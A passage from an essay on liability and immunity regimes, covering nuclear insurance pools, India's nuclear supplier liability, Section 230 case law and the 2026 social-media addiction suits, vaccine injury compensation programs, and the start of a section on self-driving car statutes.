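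Defenders of pooling answer that since every owner pays for every other owner's accident, each has a reason to make sure the others are careful. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Insurers can also inspect plants, charge more for risky ones or refuse to cover them. Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect when such efforts prevent more harm than the insurance causes by encouraging carelessness. Some proposals to copy the nuclear model for AI depend on this effect.

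Liability premiums are too small to give operators much incentive to improve safety. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for its liability insurance in 2025, so even a 50% discount for good safety would save it only about $550,000 a year. Safer operators can't earn a discount on the retrospective premium, because operators owe the same share for every reactor.

The order of events also counts against the theory. Congress created the retrospective premium in 1975, but operators had no body for inspecting one another until they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. At the time, an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another operator's accident, while Three Mile Island's owner faced a cleanup costing nearly $1 billion. Congress raised that maximum to $63 million only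 in 1988, when INPO was already well established.

A more likely motive was the fear that another accident anywhere would bring stricter regulation or turn the public against every plant. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to examine each plant, then grades it and reports the results to the company's chief executive. It also compares companies in front of their peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees found that this pressure worked partly because the NRC could close a plant whose managers ignored their peers.

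Insurance reinforced the system. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer for plant damage, has taken INPO's grades into account in its terms. It has more at stake than the liability pool in an accident like Three Mile Island, where the damage was mostly on the site. But INPO, stricter regulation and the new property insurance requirement arrived within a few years of each other and applied to the whole industry, so nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. In the early years, when the retrospective premium was smallest, it probably contributed least.

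### India's liability for suppliers

The American model influenced international treaties of 1960 and 1963 that likewise made the operator responsible for nuclear accidents. In 1988 Congress adopted a related design for commercial space launches. The launch company buys insurance, and the government may pay claims above the insured amount, up to a limit.

India departed from the model in 2010, when its parliament passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act with Bhopal in mind. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant there had killed thousands of people and ended in a $470 million settlement. The Act capped the operator's liability but let the operator recover money from its suppliers after paying victims. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* lists three grounds for recovery: a contract that provided for it, an intentional act, or a supplier's conduct, including defective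 equipment and substandard services. India thus widened suppliers' liability without having had a major nuclear accident.

It also tested whether suppliers would stay away without liability protection, as American manufacturers had threatened to do in the 1950s. Congress gave those manufacturers protection, so nobody learned whether they would have carried out the threat. India refused to do the same, and foreign suppliers largely stayed away. CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that they considered the risk commercially unviable, and that an insurance pool set up in 2015 did not persuade them because of its cost and the liability that remained. No American or French company built a reactor in India while the act was in force.

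World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* calls liability the second barrier, after a 1962 law that kept private companies from owning or operating nuclear plants. Russia's state nuclear company went on building reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, which suggests that the liability act mainly deterred suppliers without a government to absorb the risk. There is also no sign that the act made reactors safer, and a supplier that declines to sell has no opportunity to take more care.

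India repealed the act in December 2025. Under its replacement, the SHANTI Act, an operator can recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or someone caused the accident intentionally. The same law ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). If foreign companies start selling reactors to India, it will be hard to tell how much the new liability rule contributed.

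## Immunity for websites under Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for most of what their users post, however large the harm, whereas the nuclear industry is liable up to a cap. Congress wrote a short text, and judges have decided most of what it means in practice.

### Two rulings about bulletin boards

In defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a false statement it prints as if it had made the statement itself, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement. In the early 1990s, courts in New York had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

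In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge treated CompuServe as the distributor of a newsletter that another company produced for one of CompuServe's forums. In a passage quoted by the Digital Media Law Project, the judge compared the service to a library, bookstore or newsstand, which could not feasibly check everything it carried. CompuServe won because it had no reason to know about the disputed statements.

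Prodigy, a rival service, lost on the same issue in May 1995. An unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a securities firm, and its president of criminal fraud. Prodigy used software to screen posts for offensive language and appointed "Board Leaders" to enforce its guidelines. Judge Stuart Ain held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that the ruling opened the way to a trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care. That trial never took place, and the firm's president later pleaded guilty to fraud.

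Together, the rulings gave services a reason not to look at what their users posted. Ain thought this danger was exaggerated, because customers might pay enough for a moderated service to cover the extra liability. Congress passed Section 230 before it was clear whether they would.

### What Congress wrote

Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced their bill within weeks of the ruling. Cox has said he got the idea from reading about the Prodigy case on a flight to Washington. Online services and civil liberties groups backed the bill, according to Jeff Kosseff's history *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019). The House added it to a telecommunications bill by 420 votes to 4.

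Subsection (c)(1) provides that nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This allows a service to leave a user's post up. Subsection (c)(2) allows a service to remove material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, excessively violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, and also protects suppliers of filtering tools.

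One aim listed in *47 USCS § 230* is to remove disincentives to develop and use blocking and filtering technology. Yet subsection (c)(1) doesn't require a service to filter anything, or even to act in good faith, so it is a liability shield but not a safe harbor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports the law, calls the immunity "broad — but not absolute" in *Section 230* (2019). It doesn't apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property claims, or material that the service helped to create or develop.

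### How Zeran extended the protection

Shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that made light of the attack. The posts gave Kenneth Zeran's first name and telephone number, and he received death threats. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but similar ones kept appearing for weeks. Zeran sued AOL for taking unreasonably long to remove the posts, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen out the later messages.

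Wilkinson (1997), writing for a federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online*, held that Section 230 protected AOL even if it had notice of the harm. Zeran's lawyers had plausibly argued that the new statute barred courts from treating AOL as a publisher but did not mention distributors, who can be liable for defamatory statements they know about. The court rejected this reading because it considered a distributor one kind of publisher for this purpose.

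On practical grounds, Wilkinson argued that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever people complained about. Suppose a post earns a service $1 in advertising and has a 1% chance of leading to $10,000 in damages. The service would delete it to avoid an expected $100 in damages, even if the post were worth $500 to its readers. Wilkinson also thought that liability based on knowledge would discourage services from looking for harmful posts, since finding one could make them liable.

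FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court's opinion went beyond the statute and its legislative history, turning a law meant to encourage screening into a general protection for online speech. Justice Clarence Thomas similarly criticized the case law in 2020. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that precautions cost money, so a service that is immune whether or not it takes them can be expected to choose the "do-nothing option".

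The Supreme Court declined to review *Zeran* in 1998, and many other federal courts followed the decision, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online Inc. (4th Cir.)*. A court decision made after the incident thus settled how far the statute reached. The statute covered conduct that predated it because Zeran filed his suit after it took effect.

*Herrick v. Grindr* shows how broad the immunity could be. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick and others complained to the company about 100 times. He argued that the app lacked basic safety features, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his main claims in 2019.

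### FOSTA and the withdrawal of services

Congress first cut back the immunity in response to Backpage, a classified advertising site that traffickers used to sell sex with children. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by three young women who said Backpage had designed its posting rules to help their traffickers. A Senate investigation then found that the company had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that a girl was underage.

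The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law in April 2018, made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also created an exception to Section 230 that allowed trafficking victims to sue a website whose own conduct violated the federal trafficking law. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), an appeals court read that exception narrowly. It held that victims must show that the website itself knowingly took part in or benefited from trafficking, and that ignoring what users do is not enough.

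Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not risk its other services. Wilkinson had predicted this response. When a section of a site earns little and carries a large legal risk, closing it costs less than policing it. In terms of the economic model, FOSTA reduced the level of activity, but there is much less evidence that it increased care.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. It also found that the market had spread across many sites, some of them overseas, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. Prosecutors used older laws to seize Backpage, the largest target, five days before the president signed FOSTA.

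That sequence weakens most research on the law's effects. *Erased* (Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, 2020) surveyed 98 sex workers who used the internet and 38 who worked on the street. About 72% of the online group reported less economic stability, and about a third of respondents reported more violence from clients. The survey had no comparison group and no random sample. It is good evidence that some people lost safer ways of finding and screening clients, but it can't separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure, or show whether trafficking fell.

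### From user posts to product design

Courts narrowed the immunity more than Congress did, mainly by asking whether a lawsuit concerned what users posted or what the company built. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons' car had reached 123 miles per hour, and many users believed that the app rewarded speeds above 100. The appeals court let the negligent design claim proceed because Snap could have met its duty to make a reasonably safe product without monitoring or changing anyone's messages. Snap removed the filter the following month. One withdrawal after one ruling proves little in general, but Snap could easily have taken this precaution years earlier.

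A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. It drew on a Supreme Court opinion from that year that treated platforms' choices about what to display as expression. Another federal appeals court rejected liability for a recommendation algorithm in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A company may therefore face different rules for the same product in different parts of the country.

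The distinction between design and content is easiest to defend when a feature, like Snapchat's filter, would be dangerous whatever people posted. Autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, is harder to classify because few people would watch for hours if the videos were dull. But a company can add a pause between videos without judging any of them, which avoids the problem that worried Wilkinson.

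### The trials of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the first of these addiction cases to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and it had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that jurors awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

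Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. Meta replied that Section 230 should defeat the whole case because she was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

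A second Los Angeles trial ended in early November before a jury heard the case. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes Meta's settlements with the two teenage plaintiffs, who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Snap, the last defendant, settled during jury selection. By settling, the companies have kept the number of verdicts low, as Galanter's account of repeat players would predict.

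Meta also lost in New Mexico, where the state sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law. A jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users. Claims like this avoid much of the dispute over Section 230 because they concern the company's own statements. In August a judge added $567 million for creating a public nuisance, a claim that governments traditionally brought over problems such as polluted water or blocked roads. The judge also required changes, including monthly limits on teenagers' use and tighter controls on adults' contact with minors, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Meta said it would appeal.

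The same month, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's attempt to stop a large group of federal cases before trial. It held that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, so a company generally has to wait for a final judgment to appeal. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that 2,400 lawsuits could proceed although the court had not ruled on the law's scope. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) argues that Meta can afford years of litigation, but that smaller services cannot and will remove lawful speech to avoid it.

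Sixteen days after that ruling, and eight days into a trial, Meta announced a settlement with most of the states. It would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if rival companies adopt similar protections (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). The minimum averages $1.2 billion a year, about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion (Associated Press, 2026, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*).

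The product changes may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use and a ban on showing them how many likes a post has. An independent auditor would check compliance. The deal still needed a court's approval when the states announced it. The daily limit would fall to one hour if other platforms agreed to similar terms, which suggests that fear of losing teenagers to competitors was one obstacle to stricter limits.

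### What immunity did to safety

After the Prodigy ruling, a service that removed some abuse risked liability for whatever it missed. Defenders of Section 230 can point out that the statute ended that risk. Platforms now remove enormous amounts of lawful but unpleasant material, partly because advertisers and users dislike it. *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) argues that American law's leniency toward online services helps explain why so many successful ones were American.

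Critics reply that these commercial pressures are weakest when the harm falls on people the service does not need to please, such as Zeran, or comes from a feature that keeps users watching. Meta knew of possible harms from such features. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published an internal Meta slide stating that Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from self-reports by girls who already had such issues, so it does not establish how much harm the app caused. Instagram had started testing hidden like counts in 2019 and made them optional in 2021. The states obtained a ban on visible like counts for minors only after years of litigation.

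In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed limiting immunity to services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses. This would restore services' legal incentive to fix known problems. But courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable, and a small website could spend more litigating that question than it would owe in damages.

Evidence from other legal rules supports both sides. Under American copyright law, a service keeps its protection only if it removes infringing material after notice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated, and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. Wilkinson's fear of mistaken deletions was therefore reasonable.

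In 2017, Germany adopted a stronger rule that allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that systematically failed to handle complaints about illegal posts. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2022) compared places with more and less far-right social media use before and after the law. Posts became less hateful, and anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. The study suggests that legal pressure can change moderation enough to affect events offline, although a regulator's fines may work differently from lawsuits by injured people.

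Neither study shows what American platforms would have done without Section 230. The law took effect across the country at once, when the industry was small, so no comparable US market went without it. European law generally withdraws a host's protection once the host knows about illegal content, but the largest platforms there are American and offer much the same products in both places. Comparing Europe with the US would also pick up differences in speech law, litigation costs and investment. American platforms grew after 1996 and failed to fix some harms, but without a good comparison, this is weak evidence that they needed the immunity or that liability would have prevented the harms.

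### Text that an AI model writes

Whether the immunity covers a chatbot's answer depends on who created the answer. The statute protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided, and its definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A developer whose model composes new sentences seems to fit that definition. The developer has a better argument for immunity when the model only quotes a website or repeats what a user typed.

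Cox and Wyden told the Washington Post in 2023 that their law does not cover what generative AI tools produce. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a Supreme Court hearing that year, saying that a program that writes poetry or polemics does more than select and arrange other people's material. Neither statement binds a court, and judges have rarely had to decide the question because AI developers have mostly relied on other defenses.

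## A compensation fund in place of lawsuits over vaccines

Congress has protected vaccine makers from lawsuits three times. Each time it gave injured people someone else to claim against, whereas it offered nothing to people harmed by websites when it protected those from lawsuits. It acted in 1976 just before a mass vaccination campaign, in 1986 after a wave of lawsuits, and in 2005 for emergencies that had not yet happened. Because all three laws cover the same kind of product, they allow a fairer comparison of early and late rules than two unrelated industries would, although their terms also differ.

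### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a strain of swine flu, and one of them died. Federal officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and decided to vaccinate almost the whole population. Insurers worried about lawsuits. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had held the maker of a polio vaccine liable for not warning a family of a known risk. In a campaign this large, many people would fall ill by coincidence soon after their shots and might blame the vaccine. At the end of July the insurers said they would not cover the campaign on any terms.

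Within two weeks Congress passed the law that made the federal government the defendant in the makers' place. Chief Judge Stapleton explained in *Gaul v. United States* (1984) that the law was meant to encourage the companies to supply the vaccine. The government could still recover some costs from the makers, and they obtained $230 million of liability insurance, according to *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* by GAO, Congress's auditors.

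Vaccination began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the program in mid-December because they had found a link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims for a total of about $3.16 billion. The government had paid 11 of them, for $36,600. It eventually paid tens of millions of dollars, a few percent of what claimants asked for. In 1978 the government agreed that people with Guillain-Barré did not have to prove that anyone was careless, but they still had to prove that the vaccine had caused their illness. Andrew Varga received his shot in October 1976 and fell ill the following February. The government rejected his claim in January 1979, and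 a federal court in Ohio did not rule on the cause of his illness until 1983, in *Varga v. United States*.

The arrangement probably did little damage to the makers' incentives, because the government made most of the important decisions. It chose the strain, tested the vaccine and decided how many people should get it. Making the government liable therefore put the cost on the party that controlled how widely the vaccine was used. In 1977 GAO suggested that Congress consider full federal liability if the health department kept testing and approving every batch. It also urged Congress to settle a national policy before the next mass campaign, but Congress did not do so until 2005.

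### The lawsuits over whooping cough vaccine

The older vaccine against pertussis, or whooping cough, contained whole killed bacteria. Doctors gave it with diphtheria and tetanus vaccines in a shot called DTP. The shot often caused fever and occasionally seizures, and many parents came to believe that it also caused permanent brain damage. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, attributes this concern partly to sensational television programs.

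According to a later Supreme Court account, families filed only nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress was therefore responding to companies that had already left the market, not just threatened to leave.

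A small study suggests that many families were suing over harm that the pertussis vaccine had not caused. Samuel Berkovic and colleagues (2006) tested 14 people whose doctors had blamed the vaccine for their epilepsy and brain damage, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Liability for harm that a product did not cause makes the product more expensive to sell, and the maker has no useful way to reduce that cost by being careful.

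### A claim under the 1986 act

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act moved most claims from the ordinary courts to a no-fault program. The program now covers 16 kinds of vaccine, including the seasonal flu shot.

Suppose a woman develops severe shoulder pain within 48 hours of a flu shot. She files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the US Court of Federal Claims, and the vaccine's maker takes no part. Government doctors review her medical records, Justice Department lawyers represent the Secretary, and one of eight judge-like officials called special masters decides the claim.

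The special master first consults the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries, including shoulder injury, and the period in which symptoms of each must begin. If the woman's symptoms fit and have lasted long enough, the law presumes that the shot caused them unless the government proves another cause. For an injury not on the table, she would need a medical theory connecting it to the vaccine, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

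A claimant who wins can receive her medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The program pays $250,000 for a death, and Congress has never adjusted either figure for inflation. The program awards no punitive damages. It pays the claimant's lawyer separately, and may do so even if she loses, provided she had reasonable grounds for the claim.

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot carries a tax of $2.25. The rate does not depend on the maker's safety record. Suppose a company sells 10 million doses a year and they lead to 20 awards, which is about the program's average rate since 2006. If a new design halved the number of awards, the fund would save nearly $3.8 million a year at its average award, but the company would owe the same tax. The retrospective premium for nuclear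 operators has the same problem, because each operator pays an equal share.

Congress originally taxed vaccines at different rates, charging $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 6 cents for a dose without the pertussis component. But the higher rate applied to every pertussis vaccine, including purified versions with fewer side effects, so even this tax did not reward a safer design. Congress replaced it with the flat rate in 1997.

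Injured people cannot sue a vaccine maker for more than $1,000 until they have gone through the program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes two ways to leave it. A petitioner can reject the judgment, giving up any award, and then sue, or can withdraw if the special master has not decided within 240 days. Claims often take longer than that, averaging two to three years.

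Those who do sue face further limits. The law presumes that a vaccine maker gave proper warnings if it followed federal labeling rules, and it generally bars punitive damages against a maker that complied with federal requirements. It also bars claims over "unavoidable" side effects, and lawyers disputed the meaning of that word for more than 20 years.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of receiving Lederle's DTP vaccine in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, one month after the government had removed her seizure disorder from the injury table. A special master found that they had not proved causation. Her parents rejected the judgment and sued Wyeth, which by then owned Lederle's vaccine business, arguing that the company should have sold a safer design.

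The Supreme Court ruled for Wyeth in 2011 by six votes to two. The act protects makers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that this wording takes the vaccine's design as given and makes liability depend only on whether the maker produced and labeled the vaccine correctly. If a different design counted as a way of avoiding a side effect, he argued, almost every side effect would be avoidable and the word "unavoidable" would have no purpose.

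Scalia also pointed out that the safest design is not always the best, because a maker can often reduce side effects by making a vaccine less effective. A jury sees the injured child in court, but not the other children who would have caught the disease if the vaccine had been less effective.

In a dissent joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that "unavoidable" already meant, in product liability law, a side effect that the maker could not have prevented with a feasible design that kept the product's benefits. She would have required makers to prove this in each case. She also warned that the majority had left a "regulatory vacuum", because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell but does not normally require the maker to develop a better one.

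The ruling ended claims over vaccine design, but makers had not been sure of that protection before 2011. Most courts had read the act as Scalia did, but Georgia's highest court had allowed a design claim in 2008. Vaccine improvements between 1986 and 2011 therefore cannot show how makers behave when they know they are immune from such claims.

### Immunity declared before an emergency

The PREP Act of 2005 followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and fears of a flu pandemic. It lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services declare that a vaccine, drug or other product is needed for a public health emergency. The declaration protects the product's makers, distributors and users from nearly all liability. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Because the Act was already in place when COVID-19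 arrived, Congress did not need to negotiate with insurers as it had in 1976.

Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Officials at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which also helps run the 1986 program, decide the claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* notes that no court can review their decisions, and that the program pays only medical expenses, lost income and a death benefit. It does not pay for pain and suffering or lawyers' fees.

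The results come from HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), which covers the 1986 program to August 1, 2026, and HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), which covers the PREP Act program to June 1. HRSA's summary of the PREP Act program gives no average award, so the average in the table is based on a tally of the program's published payments in *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026), an article in thevaccinecourt, a newsletter that follows both programs.

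| | 1986 program | PREP Act program (COVID-19 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,152 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| Awards paid | 13,283 | 60 |
| Average award | About $378,000 | About $124,000 |
| Time limit for filing an injury claim | Three years from first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Congressional appropriations |

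The average for COVID-19 claims is misleading because one $5.9 million award makes up most of the total. Without it, the average is about $26,000. KFF found that 74% of awards across all the emergencies the program has covered were below $10,000. Awards under the 1986 program have also become smaller, averaging about $138,000 in fiscal year 2025, as shoulder injuries have become a larger share of its cases.

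Some of the difference in success rates reflects the strength of the claims. Public suspicion of COVID-19 vaccines may have led to many weak claims, as happened in the 1986 program when thousands of families alleged that vaccines had caused autism. Special masters found no credible evidence of a link and dismissed those claims. Settlements also raise the older program's success rate. They account for about 60% of its awards, and the government reaches them without concluding that the vaccine caused the injury.

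But most of the PREP Act program's denials were procedural. Of the 7,298 COVID-19 claims it denied, 2,944 lacked the requested medical records and 2,633 missed the one-year deadline. About 7% of the claims that officials decided on the medical evidence succeeded. That rate is still low, partly because the program has no injury table for COVID-19 products, so each claimant has to prove that the product caused their injury.

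The program was also unprepared for the number of claims. According to GAO, it had received 491 in its first decade and then 13,333 in response to the pandemic. Congress had settled the makers' immunity in advance without providing enough staff or a dedicated source of money to compensate people who might be hurt.

The 1986 program has been relatively cheap to use. It has paid lawyers about 13 cents for every dollar awarded to petitioners, compared with the total costs of a dollar or more that Shavell cites for ordinary litigation. The 13 cents excludes the cost of the government's own doctors, lawyers and special masters.

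### What made vaccines safer

The 1986 act helped keep manufacturers in the market, but it did not bring back a large industry. By the early 2000s about five companies supplied nearly all routine childhood vaccines in the United States. Wyeth had liability protection but still stopped making its diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine around the start of 2001, which contributed to a shortage. Mergers, low prices and the cost of running vaccine factories also reduced the number of suppliers. Today two companies, Sanofi and GSK, make the pertussis components of American childhood vaccines.

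The biggest design change was the move to acellular pertussis vaccine, which contains a few purified proteins instead of whole bacteria. Japan adopted it in 1981. The FDA approved it for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and in 1997 advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it over the whole-cell version for every childhood dose. Fevers and seizures after vaccination became less common.

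The lawsuits of the 1980s gave companies a reason to want a safer vaccine, but the switch came years after Congress had moved most claims into the compensation program. By then, large trials sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health in Sweden and Italy had shown that acellular vaccines worked in infants. The CDC's preference for acellular vaccines then eliminated most of the market for the old product. Public research and public health officials' decisions therefore probably mattered more than liability, at least for the timing of the change.

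The new vaccine also supports Scalia's point about trade-offs. Its protection fades faster, which has contributed to the return of whooping cough. The United States recorded more than 48,000 cases in 2012, the most since 1955.

The history of the polio vaccine is stronger evidence that officials' recommendations shaped the market. The oral vaccine contained a weakened live virus and paralyzed roughly eight to ten Americans a year. An injected vaccine that could not cause polio had existed since 1955, and people had been winning lawsuits over the oral one since at least the 1970s. American doctors still kept using the oral vaccine, which was cheaper and better at stopping transmission, until the CDC began to change its recommendations in 1997.

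The 1986 act also contributed to safety by requiring doctors and manufacturers to report certain health problems that follow vaccination. The government set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in 1990 to collect these reports. Anyone can submit a report, and a report does not establish that the vaccine caused the problem, so VAERS is more useful for noticing possible problems than for proving them.

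In 1999 the system detected cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants who had received RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus. The CDC suspended its use in July, and Wyeth withdrew it in October, 14 months after the FDA approved it. Makers of the next rotavirus vaccines tested them for the same problem in trials of more than 60,000 infants each. In April 2021 federal officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses. The PREP Act protected the company from lawsuits, but regulators could still limit sales.

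Makers still have several reasons to improve their designs. A vaccine can take most of a market if the CDC prefers it, and may become almost worthless if the CDC stops recommending it. Makers of vaccines covered by the 1986 act can also still face some claims over manufacturing defects and inadequate warnings.

These incentives are weakest for rare side effects. A trial with 30,000 people will usually miss an injury that affects one person in a million, and neither doctors nor the CDC can prefer the safer of two vaccines until someone detects the difference. A maker that suspects such a problem has little financial reason to spend heavily on a new design, because the compensation fund will pay for the injuries either way. Sotomayor's concern is therefore reasonable, although nobody has shown how many injuries better designs would have prevented. A tax that rose with each product's record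 of injuries would restore some of the incentive without reviving the lawsuits. It would work only if the awards tracked injuries that vaccines caused, which is doubtful while most awards come from settlements.

The tax would also have to exclude injuries that the product does not cause. Needles placed too high or too deep cause many of the shoulder injuries that the program now pays for, and a vaccine maker cannot prevent those by changing the vaccine. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, notes that about 94% of recent petitions involve adults, although Congress created the program for children.

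### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became Secretary of Health and Human Services in 2025, has called the 1986 program a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption". KFF notes that he gave no evidence. He wants the program to cover more injuries, including autism. He can change the injury table by regulation after consulting an advisory commission and taking public comment, but opponents could challenge the change in court.

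Adding autism to the injury table would overwhelm the fund, which held $4.66 billion at the end of September 2025, enough for about 12,000 awards of average size. The CDC estimates that one American child in 31 has autism, which implies more than 100,000 cases among the children born each year. Claimants don't have to prove that a vaccine caused a condition listed in the table, so the program could spend most of its money on a condition that vaccines do not cause.

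In August 2025 HHS, Kennedy's department, revived a task force on safer childhood vaccines that the government had disbanded in 1998. Its duties include promoting vaccines with fewer and less serious side effects. If it relies on sound evidence, it could help fill the gap that Sotomayor identified. On October 8, 2026 the department announced a clinic for people with health problems after vaccination, a contract to update VAERS and a proposal to pay doctors for filing reports, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. Paying for reports may uncover problems that doctors now ignore, but it will make new reporting rates harder to compare with old ones.

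The department has also planned an injury table for COVID-19 products, which would spare some claimants from proving causation. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reported in July 2026 that the department was due to propose the table in November. Richard Hughes, a lawyer quoted in the article, saw some benefit in a table but worried that Kennedy could make an unscientific decision and then argue that courts could not review it.

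Congress has not passed any of the recent bills to reform the programs. One would have moved COVID-19 vaccines into the 1986 program, added special masters and raised the limits on awards. The PREP Act declaration keeps COVID-19 vaccines in the emergency program until the end of 2029.

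## Self-driving cars, from early statutes to jury verdicts

State legislatures began writing rules for self-driving cars in 2011, seven years before one killed a pedestrian. They mostly decided who counts as the driver and how much insurance a company must carry, and left other liability questions to ordinary tort law. Unlike Congress with vaccines, they set up no compensation fund and barred very few claims.

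Engineers sort self-driving technology into levels. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must always watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system. A Level 3 car does all the driving in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human driver within its "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere. The company may be the only party to blame for a Level 4 crash, whereas a Level 2 crash always involves a human driver who could be blamed.

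### Who counts as the driver

Nevada passed the first of these statutes in 2011. The New York Times reported at the time that Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, was lobbying the state for permission to operate such cars on public roads. Nevada's regulations defined the operator as the person who engages the system, even if that person is not in the car, and Florida adopted a similar definition in 2012. The definition lets police know whom to ticket. It could also lead to a negligence suit against someone who only pressed a button, though a court would still have to find that the person was careless.

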